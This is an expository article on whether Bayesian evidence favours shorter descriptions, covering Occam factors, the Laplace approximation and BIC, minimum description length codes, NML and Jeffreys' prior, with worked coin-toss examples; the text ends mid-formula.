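# Simplicity biases in Bayesian statistics: when the posterior prefers short descriptions, and why the rule fails for singular models

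## Models, posteriors and codes

In Bayesian statistics, a researcher assigns a probability to every hypothesis before seeing the data, then revises those probabilities by a fixed rule. Occam's razor is the older advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Textbooks often say that the razor follows from the Bayesian method, so that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one comes out more probable. Many writers take "simpler" to mean "shorter to describe". How far this holds depends on the kind of hypothesis and on what is being described.

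MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates the problem with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" produces it, but so does the rule that replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. The next number is 15 under the first rule and about −19.9 under the second. Both rules fit the data exactly, so goodness of fit cannot separate them. Most people pick the first. Does Bayes' rule also favour it, and if so, is that because it is shorter?

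### Bayes' rule for parameters and for models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w with d coordinates. For a coin of unknown bias, w is the probability of heads, which ranges from 0 to 1, and d is 1. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses "model" for the whole family and "point hypothesis" for a single member. The distinction is useful because Bayes' rule applies to both families and their members.

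Within one model, the researcher starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the parameter values before any data arrive. The likelihood of w is the probability that w gives to the observations x₁, …, xₙ. If the observations are independent, it is the product p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w), which for a coin with h heads and t tails is wʰ(1−w)ᵗ. The posterior, meaning the revised density over w, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant that makes the total equal to 1:

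posterior(w) = φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw.

The constant Zₙ is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over the prior. We compare models by their evidence, but can ignore it when only estimating w.

To see why, apply the same rule one level up. The posterior probability of a model M is its prior probability P(M) times its evidence Zₙ(M), divided by the overall probability of the data. That last quantity is the same for every model, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by another:

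P(M₁|data) / P(M₂|data) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [Zₙ(M₁) / Zₙ(M₂)].

If the two models have equal prior probability, their posterior odds are the ratio of their evidences. The free energy Fₙ = −log Zₙ is often easier to work with. The log odds in favour of M₁ are then Fₙ(M₂) − Fₙ(M₁), so the model with the lower free energy is more probable. Logarithms are natural unless bits are specified, and their values are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

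For the four numbers, MacKay treats "add 4" as one member of the family "add k", and lets both k and the first number be any integer from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations yields the data, so the family's evidence is about 0.0001. The rival family is cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. Its evidence is 2.5 × 10⁻¹², even after he counts the several ways of writing each fraction (−1/11 is also −2/22). With equal prior odds, which give the simpler family no advantage, the arithmetic progression is about forty million times more probable than the cubic. The gap arises because the cubic family's prior is spread over vastly more settings, nearly all of which don't fit the data. MacKay calls the resulting penalty an Occam factor. He acknowledges that the size of the gap depends on the ranges he assumed.

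A coin is a simpler example of the same effect. Suppose ten tosses give five heads in some particular order. In the first model the coin is fair, so there are no parameters and the evidence is 1/1024. The second model has one parameter, the probability w of heads, with a uniform prior. Its best fit is w = ½, where it fits as well as the first model. But its evidence is the average of w⁵(1−w)⁵ over all w, which is 1/2772. The free energies are 6.93 and 7.93 nats, and the odds are 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin. If nine of the ten tosses had landed heads, the second model's evidence would have been 1/110, and the odds would have been more than 9 to 1 in its favor.

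The evidences that one model assigns to all possible data sets of a given size must add up to 1, so a model can assign higher evidence to some data sets only by assigning lower evidence to others. The flexible coin gives each possible number of heads in ten flips probability 1/11. Only one sequence has ten heads, so it gets the full 1/11, while the 252 sequences with five heads share 1/11 among them.

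The evidence can favour a model with more parameters over one with fewer. In *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, Murray and Ghahramani (2005) considered nine points on a grid, each with one of two labels, which makes 512 possible data sets. They estimated the evidence of four models, with zero to three parameters, on every data set. The model with no parameters gave each data set probability 1/512. It therefore had the highest evidence on a large range of irregular patterns but not on regular-looking ones, and in that sense Murray and Ghahramani call it a complex model. Another model with no parameters could put probability 1/8 on each of eight chosen data sets, and counting parameters would not distinguish the two.

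### How much worse one distribution predicts than another

Bayes' rule weighs parameters by how well they predict, so we need a measure of bad prediction. Let q be the distribution that actually generates the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to another distribution p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum when x is continuous. It is the average, over data from q, of the log ratio between the probability that q gives and the probability that p gives. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

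The excess loss K(w) is the number of nats per observation by which w predicts worse than the best parameter in the model. It equals the divergence from q to p(·|w) minus the smallest value that divergence takes anywhere in the model, which is zero when the model contains q. If a coin is fair and we take its probability of heads to be 0.6, K is 0.0204 nats per toss. After a thousand tosses, the expected gap in log-likelihood is about 20 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio in the hundreds of millions.

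The Fisher information measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameter moves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces it as the matrix of second derivatives of K at the true parameter w₀, which gives the curvature of K at its minimum. For a coin it is 1/(w₀(1−w₀)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Close to w₀, the excess loss is roughly half the Fisher information times the squared error in w. For the fair coin, this gives 2 × (0.1)² = 0.02 at w = 0.6, very near the exact value.

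A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The coin model is regular for biases strictly between 0 and 1. Neural networks are singular because many settings of their weights compute the same function.

### Why a probability is also a code length

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Here is one for a source with four symbols:

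| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

A receiver who gets 0110100 needs no commas, because the only way to split it is 0, 110, 10, 0, which spells "acba". Grünwald gives an example of a code that lacks the prefix property, with a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, where 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

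Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have. A prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if the sum of the terms 2⁻ˡ is at most 1. For the table the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1, so shortening one of these codewords requires lengthening another. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats each codeword as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The codeword 10 then covers all numbers that begin 0.10, an interval of length ¼, and a codeword of length l covers an interval of length 2⁻ˡ. Two such intervals overlap only if one codeword begins the other. In a prefix code the intervals are therefore disjoint, and since they all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1. Conversely, if a set of lengths satisfies the inequality, we can cut the matching intervals from the left end of the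 segment, longest first, and each interval gives a codeword.

Kraft's inequality lets us convert code lengths into probabilities and back. Given a prefix code with codeword lengths l, the numbers 2⁻ˡ behave as probabilities, except that they may sum to less than 1. Given a distribution P, there is a prefix code whose length for x is −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole bit. The rounding hardly matters if we encode a long sequence as a single message, because it then adds at most one bit in total. Grünwald ignores the rounding, treats code lengths and probabilities as the same objects, and never uses actual codewords. In nats, a message of probability p has length −log p.

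How well a code matches its source also determines the average message length. In the table, every length equals −log₂ of the symbol's probability, and the average is 1.75 bits per symbol, against 2 bits for a code that gives all four symbols equal length. If the four symbols were equally likely, the code in the table would average 2.25 bits, 0.25 more than the equal-length code. This excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the one in the table. In general, the shortest code in the long run is the one that matches the true distribution, and the divergence is the excess length per symbol of any other code, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. So when the model contains the truth, the excess loss K(w) is also the number of extra nats per observation we use by encoding the data with w.

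The evidence is a probability distribution over data sets, so it has a code too, and that code's length for the data is −log Zₙ, the free energy. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, treat this code as one of several ways to represent a whole model by a single distribution. They point out that for the coin model the resulting distribution is not itself a coin. The tosses are no longer independent under it, because each head raises the probability of heads on the next toss. In the example with five heads, the fair-coin model describes the ten tosses in 10 bits and the flexible model needs 11.4. Here the answer to the opening question is yes, almost trivially, because with equal prior odds, comparing the models' probabilities and comparing their description lengths for the data both use the same two numbers. The more probable model therefore always has the shorter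 description.

### The shortest program

All these code lengths depend on a chosen distribution. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to avoid that choice. It uses a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and defines C(x) as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The usual letter is K, but K already stands for the excess loss here. A very short program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a string of 10,000 digits. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly contains the whole string. Grünwald shows this by counting. There are too few short strings to give each long string its own short code, so under any fixed code the chance of compressing random tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

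The choice of machine affects complexity only by a bounded amount. Suppose machine A can run an interpreter for the programs of machine B. Any program for B then runs on A if we put the interpreter in front of it, so the shortest program on A is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in reverse. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, a result known as the invariance theorem. The constant becomes negligible for long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else, so which of two short strings counts as simpler may depend on the syntax of the programming language. Grünwald notes a second obstacle, that no algorithm can compute C(x) for every x.

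Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to a probability distribution over strings. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the programs form a prefix code, and we can define m(x) as the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that print x, where l is the program's length. This sum is the probability that the machine prints x when coin tosses supply its program. The main theorem on this subject in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* is that C(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, equals −log₂ m(x) up to a constant. Random programs therefore print a string relatively often if it has a short program.

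For a function f, such as the one a trained network computes, C(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f's output for every input.

### What a description length describes

The phrase "description length" can refer to data, to a parameter value or to a function, and the three lengths can differ enormously. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states an inequality that keeps two of the costs apart. For any computable distribution P,

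C(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + C(P) + a constant.

One way to describe x is to state P first and then send x in the code that matches P. Suppose x is 10,000 binary digits, one in five of which is a 1, and P is a coin with that bias. Stating the parameter, the bias, to two decimal places takes only about 7 bits, while sending the digits takes about 7,200.

Parameters of very different lengths can compute the same function. In a model that predicts y as a × b × x, setting a = 1 and b = 1 gives the function y = x. Setting a = 0.73915 and b to its reciprocal gives the same function, and therefore the same C(f), but takes many more digits to write down. The length of a parameter also depends on how precisely we state it. MacKay notes that rounding the parameters more coarsely shortens the parameter message but usually lengthens the data message, because the rounded values fit worse.

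The length of a function depends on the language used to describe it. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allow any assignment of lengths ℓ(f) to functions that satisfies Kraft's inequality. At most 2ᵏ functions can then have a length of k bits or less, and 2^(−ℓ(f)) acts as the prior weight of f. One such language stores a network at 16 bits per parameter, so a network with a billion parameters has a length of 16 billion bits even if it only outputs zero, which a one-line program could also do.

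For any model and any prior, Bayes' rule relates posterior odds to the code length of the data. In a model with parameters, the prior weight of a function f is the total prior probability of all the parameter values that compute it, but Bayes' rule does not require this weight to be larger when C(f) is smaller.

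## How the evidence penalises parameters in a regular model

For the coin we could calculate the evidence exactly, but for most models the integral that defines it has no closed form. If the model is regular and n is large, we can approximate the integral from the shape of the likelihood near its peak. This method, the Laplace approximation, also gives the size of the penalty for each parameter.

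### The Laplace approximation

Write L(w) for the log likelihood of the n observations at w, and ŵ for the value of w that maximises it. The evidence is then

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) exp(L(w)) dw.

We first show that only parameters near ŵ contribute much to the evidence. Suppose the model contains the true distribution, at w₀. For large n, L(w₀) − L(w) is close to nK(w), so the likelihood at w is about exp(−nK(w)) times the likelihood at w₀. A regular model is identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, so K is zero only at w₀. The likelihood therefore has a single dominant peak, which narrows around w₀ as data accumulate.

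Next, we expand L to second order around ŵ. The slope is zero at a maximum, so the linear term vanishes and

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) − (n/2) (w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ).

Here I is the matrix of second derivatives of −L at ŵ, divided by n, and it approaches the Fisher information as n grows. If ŵ lies on the edge of the parameter space, as it does for a coin that has landed heads every time, the slope of L there need not be zero. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) lists an interior maximum among the conditions that real problems most often violate.

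Over the narrow region that matters, a smooth prior hardly changes, so we can replace φ(w) with φ(ŵ) and take it outside the integral. What remains is a Gaussian integral. With one parameter it equals √(2π/(nI)). With d parameters we can rotate the coordinates to line up with the principal axes of I, and the integral becomes a product of d such terms, one for each eigenvalue:

(2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det I).

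This step requires an invertible Fisher information. If one eigenvalue were zero, the quadratic would be flat in that direction and the integral would be infinite. Multiplying the pieces together and taking minus the logarithm gives

Fₙ ≈ −L(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det I − log φ(ŵ).

The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second is the penalty for parameters. The range of parameter values that fit well shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d directions, so each parameter adds a penalty of ½ log n nats. The other three terms stay roughly constant as n grows.

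*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model that isn't identifiable. Each observation is normal with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and the prior on w is uniform from −α to α. The sine repeats every 2π, so widening the prior brings in new likelihood peaks that fit as well as the old one, and the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation counts only one peak, so its estimate of the evidence falls as α grows.

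Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, checked the ½ log n rule by simulation. Their model is a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters, two means and a mixing weight. They generated 200 data sets at each of six sizes from 50 to 100 observations, with true means of −2 and 2. According to the formula, twice the log evidence, measured relative to the true distribution's likelihood, should fall by 3 for each unit increase in log n. The fitted decrease was 2.98. The rule fails for the same model when the data come from a single normal distribution, because the Fisher information is not invertible there. Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with another number in such cases.

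### The Occam factor and the BIC

Everything in the formula except the fit term belongs to the Occam factor, the amount by which the evidence falls short of the best-fit likelihood. With one parameter and a uniform prior of width W, the factor is

√(2π/(nI)) / W.

The posterior is then approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√(nI), so the numerator is about 2.5 posterior standard deviations. The evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood multiplied by the fraction of the prior's range that remains plausible given the data. MacKay interprets the Occam factor as this fraction, the posterior width divided by the prior width.

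In 1978 Gideon Schwarz kept only the terms that grow with n. The result is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −L(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Many authors double the BIC, which doesn't change the ranking of models. The BIC is easy to compute because it needs neither the prior nor the Fisher information, but its error does not shrink as n grows.

Leaving out the prior amounts to choosing a normal prior centred on ŵ, with covariance equal to the inverse of I. This is called the unit information prior because it carries as much information as a single observation. Its density at ŵ is √(det I)/(2π)^(d/2), and substituting this into the Laplace formula cancels all three constant terms exactly. The prior is odd in that we can't centre it until we have seen the data.

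Drton and Plummer note that the BIC is consistent for a wide range of problems, meaning that the probability that it selects the smallest true model tends to 1 as n grows. They add that many other penalties would also be consistent. The BIC uses (d/2) log n specifically because the evidence scales this way. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed for good prediction instead, and its penalty is 1 nat per parameter however large n is.

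### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. As we did for ten tosses, we compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias under a uniform prior. The unknown-bias model fits best at ŵ = 0.6, where the likelihood is about 7.5 times that of the fair coin.

The Fisher information at 0.6 is 1/(0.6 × 0.4) = 4.17 per toss, or 417 for 100 tosses, so the Occam factor is approximately √(2π/417) = 0.123. The exact evidence for the unknown bias is 60! 40!/101!, which gives an Occam factor of 0.122. Multiplying 7.5 by 0.122 gives 0.91, so the evidence slightly favours the fair coin, by 1.1 to 1.

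| Score, in nats (lower is better) | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit only, −L(ŵ) | 69.31 | 67.30 | 7.5 to 1 for unknown bias |
| Exact free energy | 69.31 | 69.41 | 1.10 to 1 for fair |
| Laplace approximation | 69.31 | 69.40 | 1.09 to 1 for fair |
| BIC | 69.31 | 69.60 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |

The AIC would choose the unknown bias, since a gain of 2 nats in fit exceeds a charge of 1.

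With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the penalty would be larger, with an Occam factor of 0.039. But the fit would favour the unknown bias by more than 500 million to 1, so the evidence would still favour it by about 20 million to 1. On a log scale, the gain in fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only in proportion to log n, so the evidence eventually favours including a parameter that captures a real effect.

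### How far this is Occam's razor

The calculation reproduces one form of the razor. If an extra parameter does not improve a regular model's fit, the evidence eventually favours the simpler model, without a penalty added by hand. But the size of the penalty depends on the prior. If we had expected a moderate bias at most, and made the prior uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, its density near 0.6 would double. The odds would then be 1.8 to 1 in favour of the unknown bias, so the preferred model would change even though the data and the number of parameters stayed the same.

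Making the prior on one parameter ten times wider lowers its density by a factor of 10, which lowers the log evidence by log 10 = 2.3 nats at every sample size n. The ½ log n penalty grows by the same amount when the sample becomes a hundred times larger. Widening the priors on ten parameters in this way lowers the log evidence by 23 nats, which reduces the model's odds by a factor of ten billion.

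An example from Mattei shows that this penalty may have little to do with what the model implies about the world. A single observation x is normal with variance 1. One model fixes its mean at zero, and the other gives the mean a normal prior with standard deviation s. Suppose x = 3. With s = 10, the evidence favours the free mean by 8.6 to 1. With s = 1,000, it favours the zero mean by 11 to 1. Yet the free model's estimate of the mean barely moves, from 2.97 to 3.00. For any fixed x, the evidence favours the zero mean once s is large enough. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, and it's awkward because people often choose very wide priors in the hope of being neutral.

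Mattei also demonstrates the paradox on real data, in a regression that predicts daily ozone levels in New York from wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. As he widens the prior on the regression coefficients, the posterior probability that each variable matters falls, until the analysis excludes all three. Three standard methods for setting the width automatically give values far from that extreme.

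The complexity that the evidence penalises belongs to a model together with its prior. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) lists both more parameters and wider priors as reasons for lower evidence, and *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) warns that the notion of complexity a prior implies may not suit the task. A wide prior makes a vaguer prediction about the data, so the penalty is deserved if the prior states what someone believed in advance. But if the prior is a default setting in a software package, the penalty reflects that default.

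The evidence also does not penalise a model for being designed to fit data already seen. After seeing the 100 tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This model has no free parameters and its evidence is 1, so it beats the fair coin by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Its low prior probability offsets this advantage. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such models, one for each sequence, and if they share their prior probability equally, none can have more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Mattei therefore distinguishes two razors in Bayesian practice, the Occam factor and the "simplicity postulate" of Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who gave simpler laws a higher prior probability. The postulate has to be assumed, because calculating the evidence does not supply it.

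### Whether higher evidence means better predictions

People who choose between models often want the one that will predict new data best. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence is a poor guide to this. The rules of probability let us write the log evidence as a sum of n terms,

log Zₙ = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂|x₁) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each term scores the model's prediction of one observation from those before it. The late terms show how well the model predicts once it has learned from the data. The early terms mostly reflect the prior, but they count just as much. A model with a vague prior can lose so badly on the first few observations that it never catches up, even if it soon becomes the better predictor.

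Their clearest example is a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies, with amplitudes that tend to shrink as the frequency rises. They sampled 100 noisy points and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. Every coefficient had the same normal prior with variance 1. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. But the smaller model had the higher log evidence, 53.8 against 28.9, and its evidence stayed higher until n reached 297.

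When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior whose width shrinks with frequency, as the true amplitudes do, it had the higher evidence and fitted almost identically after 50 points. The number of coefficients had not changed, so the problem came from the original prior. The evidence had still correctly measured how well each model predicts all 100 points in order, starting with no data. Under the original priors, the smaller model was better at that task, although the larger one was better at predicting only the next point.

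They also compared 25 neural networks for image classification, using a Laplace estimate of the evidence. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. With wider priors the correlation turned negative, although the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy. This result is weaker evidence against Bayesian model comparison than the curve example, because neural networks are singular and the Laplace formula is not justified for them. It counts against the common practice of ranking networks by that formula.

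One reply comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which proves upper bounds on a model's expected loss on new data. Mattei describes a theorem by Pascal Germain and colleagues under which the model with the highest evidence has the strongest guarantee. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same result against Lotfi and colleagues, while calling the debate far from concluded. Lotfi and colleagues had already discussed the theorem. They accept it, but argue that a better bound does not imply better performance, particularly when the bounds are loose, and that the guarantee holds only for a model fixed before anyone looks at the data. Comparing k models adds log k to the complexity term. For 25 networks, this is only 3.2 nats, but when software tunes the prior continuously to maximise the evidence, there are infinitely many candidates and the guarantee no longer holds.

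Another defence of the evidence is based on cross-validation, which means holding out some data and testing predictions on it. Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes proved in 2020 that the log evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible number of held-out points. The evidence therefore does measure prediction, but the sum includes cases where the model has been fitted to almost no data, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute the problem to these cases. As a partial remedy, they drop the early terms and score the model only after it has been fitted to part of the data. In the curve example, this conditional evidence favoured the nine-frequency model.

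Andreas Kirsch's ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* questions whether the conditional evidence adds much. Kirsch points out that it is close to ordinary cross-validation, and that the plain loss on held-out data tracked generalisation better in the neural-network experiments. He also found that Lotfi and colleagues had mistakenly reported this loss as the conditional evidence in the first version of their paper, an error they corrected in the second. In his own test, a linear regression with 64 inputs and three choices of prior and noise level, the evidence failed to identify the best predictor. The conditional version, with half the data held out, identified it only after seeing four-fifths of the data. Kirsch expects the criteria to agree once there is enough data, though flexible models may need more than is available.

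Part of the dispute was about the definition of training speed. Clare Lyle and colleagues had claimed that models which train faster have higher evidence, and Lotfi and colleagues produced a counterexample in which the faster model needed fewer observations to predict well but had lower evidence. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) defines training speed as the area under the whole learning curve, rather than the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Under that definition, the claim follows directly from the sum above, and the counterexample doesn't apply.

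Researchers still select models this way. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) scores candidate networks by their evidence, using a Laplace approximation for the settings that control the prior and the noise. Lotfi and colleagues themselves defend the evidence for comparing fixed hypotheses. Their example is the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers once tried to explain with an unseen planet or a ring of debris. Those explanations could have fit many different orbits, whereas general relativity fits the observed orbit and could have fit very few others, so its evidence is higher.

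## Why the same penalty is a code length

The Laplace approximation gives a regular model a penalty of ½ log n nats per parameter. Other researchers derived the same penalty by asking how to transmit data in as few bits as possible. Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed in 1968 preferring the hypothesis that gives the shortest message, and Jorma Rissanen published a similar idea in 1978 as the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald reports that Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by then but had developed his own mostly independently. The agreement between the Laplace approximation and the coding approach is the best reason to think that the posterior prefers short descriptions.

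Each distribution in a model has a matching code, but the sender and receiver still have to agree on how to use these codes, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out. They can do this in several ways, which give slightly different code lengths.

### How precisely to state a parameter

In a two-part code, the sender first states a parameter value and then sends the data in the code for that value. For the earlier coin, which landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the code for a bias of 0.6 takes 97.1 bits to send the tosses, against 100 for a fair coin. But the receiver doesn't know the bias is 0.6, so the sender must also state it, which uses up some of the 2.9 bits saved.

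The best-fitting bias is always the number of heads divided by 100, so there are 101 candidates, and naming one takes log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits. The total is 103.8 bits, more than the 100 bits needed with the fair coin. In general this method adds about log n per parameter, twice the Laplace penalty. Grünwald explains that the method is wasteful because neighbouring candidates are too close together to be worth naming separately.

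Suppose instead that the sender rounds the bias to a grid with spacing δ. There are about 1/δ grid values, so naming one costs log(1/δ) nats. The rounding error is at most δ/2, and the excess loss is roughly half the Fisher information I times the squared error. Over n observations, rounding therefore lengthens the data message by at most about nIδ²/8 nats. With n = 100 and I = 4.17, its value at 0.6, the costs in bits are:

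| Grid spacing | Bits to name the value | Most bits lost to rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.65 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.75 | 4.07 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 5.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.70 | 6.70 |

Halving the grid spacing δ adds one bit to the parameter's code and cuts the rounding loss to a quarter. On a fine grid there is almost no rounding loss left to remove, while on a coarse grid the rounding loss is larger than the number of bits saved by the parameter's shorter code. The total length is smallest when δ = 2/√(nI), which is two posterior standard deviations, or about 0.098 here.

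With 10,000 tosses, the best spacing is ten times finer than with 100, so the parameter takes another 3.3 bits, which is ½ log₂ 100. A model with d parameters needs a grid in d directions, each with spacing proportional to 1/√n. The parameter message therefore has length (d/2) log n plus a constant. Grünwald credits this result to Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover.

The weakness of two-part codes is that someone has to choose the code for the parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this a main problem with the crude version, because the method doesn't prescribe the choice. We could make any favoured hypothesis look simple by giving it a one-bit name. Rissanen's early answer was to choose the code with the best worst-case total length, but this required an awkward grid over the whole model. Barron's 1985 thesis used the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's probabilities,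 which is hard to find in practice.

### Codes that never state the parameter

Two-part codes also waste codewords. The sender could transmit the same 100 tosses with a bias of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, so the code reserves a codeword for each, but the sender only uses the shortest. By Kraft's inequality, the unused codewords make others longer than necessary.

The Bayesian mixture code avoids this by giving the data the summed probability Σ φ(w) p(data|w), where φ(w) is the weight of grid value w. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights. For a grid of nine equally weighted biases from 0.1 to 0.9, the two-part code needs 100.27 bits for the 60 heads and the mixture needs 99.96.

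If the prior is a density, the sum becomes the evidence integral Zₙ, so this is the earlier code, whose length is exactly the free energy. Under a uniform prior on the bias, the length is 100.13 bits, or the 69.41 nats calculated earlier. This is 3.0 bits longer than the best-fit length, and the difference is the Occam factor of 0.122 converted to bits.

The sender can also transmit the tosses one at a time, encoding each with a prediction based on the earlier ones. Rissanen and Philip Dawid developed this idea independently in 1984, and Dawid called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). It assigns the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12. The evidence under a uniform prior is the integral of w²(1−w), which is also 1/12, and the two probabilities are equal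 for every other sequence too, so the two codes are identical.

If we instead predict each toss with the bias that best fits the tosses so far, the code length can be infinite. This happens if the first two tosses are tails and the third is heads, because after two tails the best-fitting bias gives heads a probability of zero. Laplace's rule avoids the problem by adding one head and one tail to the observed counts.

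The prequential code also explains the ½ log n. In a regular model with one parameter, the estimate after i observations has a variance of about 1/(iI), where I is the Fisher information. The next prediction's average excess loss is I/2 times this variance, or about 1/(2i) nats. Adding this up over n observations gives about ½ log n. I cancels, so to leading order every parameter adds the same length to the code, however strongly it affects the data. Grünwald cautions that the general proofs for codes that predict from a single estimate assume the data come from a distribution in the model. The results for mixture codes apply more widely.

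### The best code in the worst case

The mixture code still depends on a prior. Rissanen wanted a code that treated all the distributions in a model alike, and in 1996 he adopted one that Yuri Shtarkov had described in 1987.

Shtarkov's criterion is regret, the number of extra bits a code uses compared with the best-fitting distribution in the model, chosen after seeing the data. Redundancy is measured against the true distribution instead. Kraft's inequality rules out a code with zero regret on every data set. For two coin tosses, heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1 under their own best-fitting distributions, and the two mixed sequences each have probability ¼ under theirs. These probabilities add up to 2.5, so they can't all come from a single distribution.

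Dividing the four maximised likelihoods by their sum, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Its regret is log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits for every sequence. Any other distribution must give at least one sequence a lower probability, which raises the regret for that sequence above 1.32 bits. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The logarithm of the normalising sum is the model's parametric complexity. It is zero for a model with one distribution and grows as the model becomes able to fit more data sets well.

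For 100 tosses, the sum is 13.2 and the complexity is 3.72 bits. The table compares the codes on two data sets. The first row is a benchmark that no code can match on every sequence.

| Bits needed for 100 tosses | 60 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit in hindsight | 97.10 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 100 | 100 |
| Two-part, nine biases | 100.27 | 18.37 |
| Two-part, 101 biases | 103.75 | 6.66 |
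| Mixture, uniform prior | 100.13 | 6.66 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 100.75 | 4.15 |
| NML | 100.82 | 3.72 |

The uniform mixture encodes 60 heads in 0.7 fewer bits than NML, but it needs 2.9 more bits than NML when all 100 tosses land heads. In that case the nine-bias code is much longer than either, because its grid stops at 0.9.

NML is often impractical to compute, because the sum requires refitting the model to every possible data set. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this intractable for deep neural networks and uses prequential coding instead.

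### Jeffreys' prior and the geometric term

For regular models that meet some further conditions, the parametric complexity has a simple approximation:

(d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(w)) dw,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. The first term depends only on the number of parameters and the sample size. The second is the geometric term, which depends on how the distributions change across the model. For the coin the integral is π, so the formula gives 3.65 bits, close to the exact 3.72.

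By the Laplace approximation, the regret of a mixture code has the same first term. The rest, ½ log det I(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ), generally depends on the best-fitting parameter ŵ. Under Harold Jeffreys' prior, φ(w) = √(det I(w)) / ∫ √(det I(v)) dv, the terms that depend on ŵ cancel, leaving the NML formula. For large n, Bayesian comparison with this prior agrees with NML, provided the best fit stays away from the edge of the parameter space.

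For a coin, Jeffreys' prior is highest when the probability of heads is near 0 or 1. To predict each toss with this prior, we add ½ instead of 1 to each count in Laplace's rule.

Bertrand Clarke and Barron proved a related result for redundancy. If the data come from a parameter w₀, the mixture code exceeds the true distribution's code by an average of

(d/2) log(n/2πe) + ½ log det I(w₀) − log φ(w₀)

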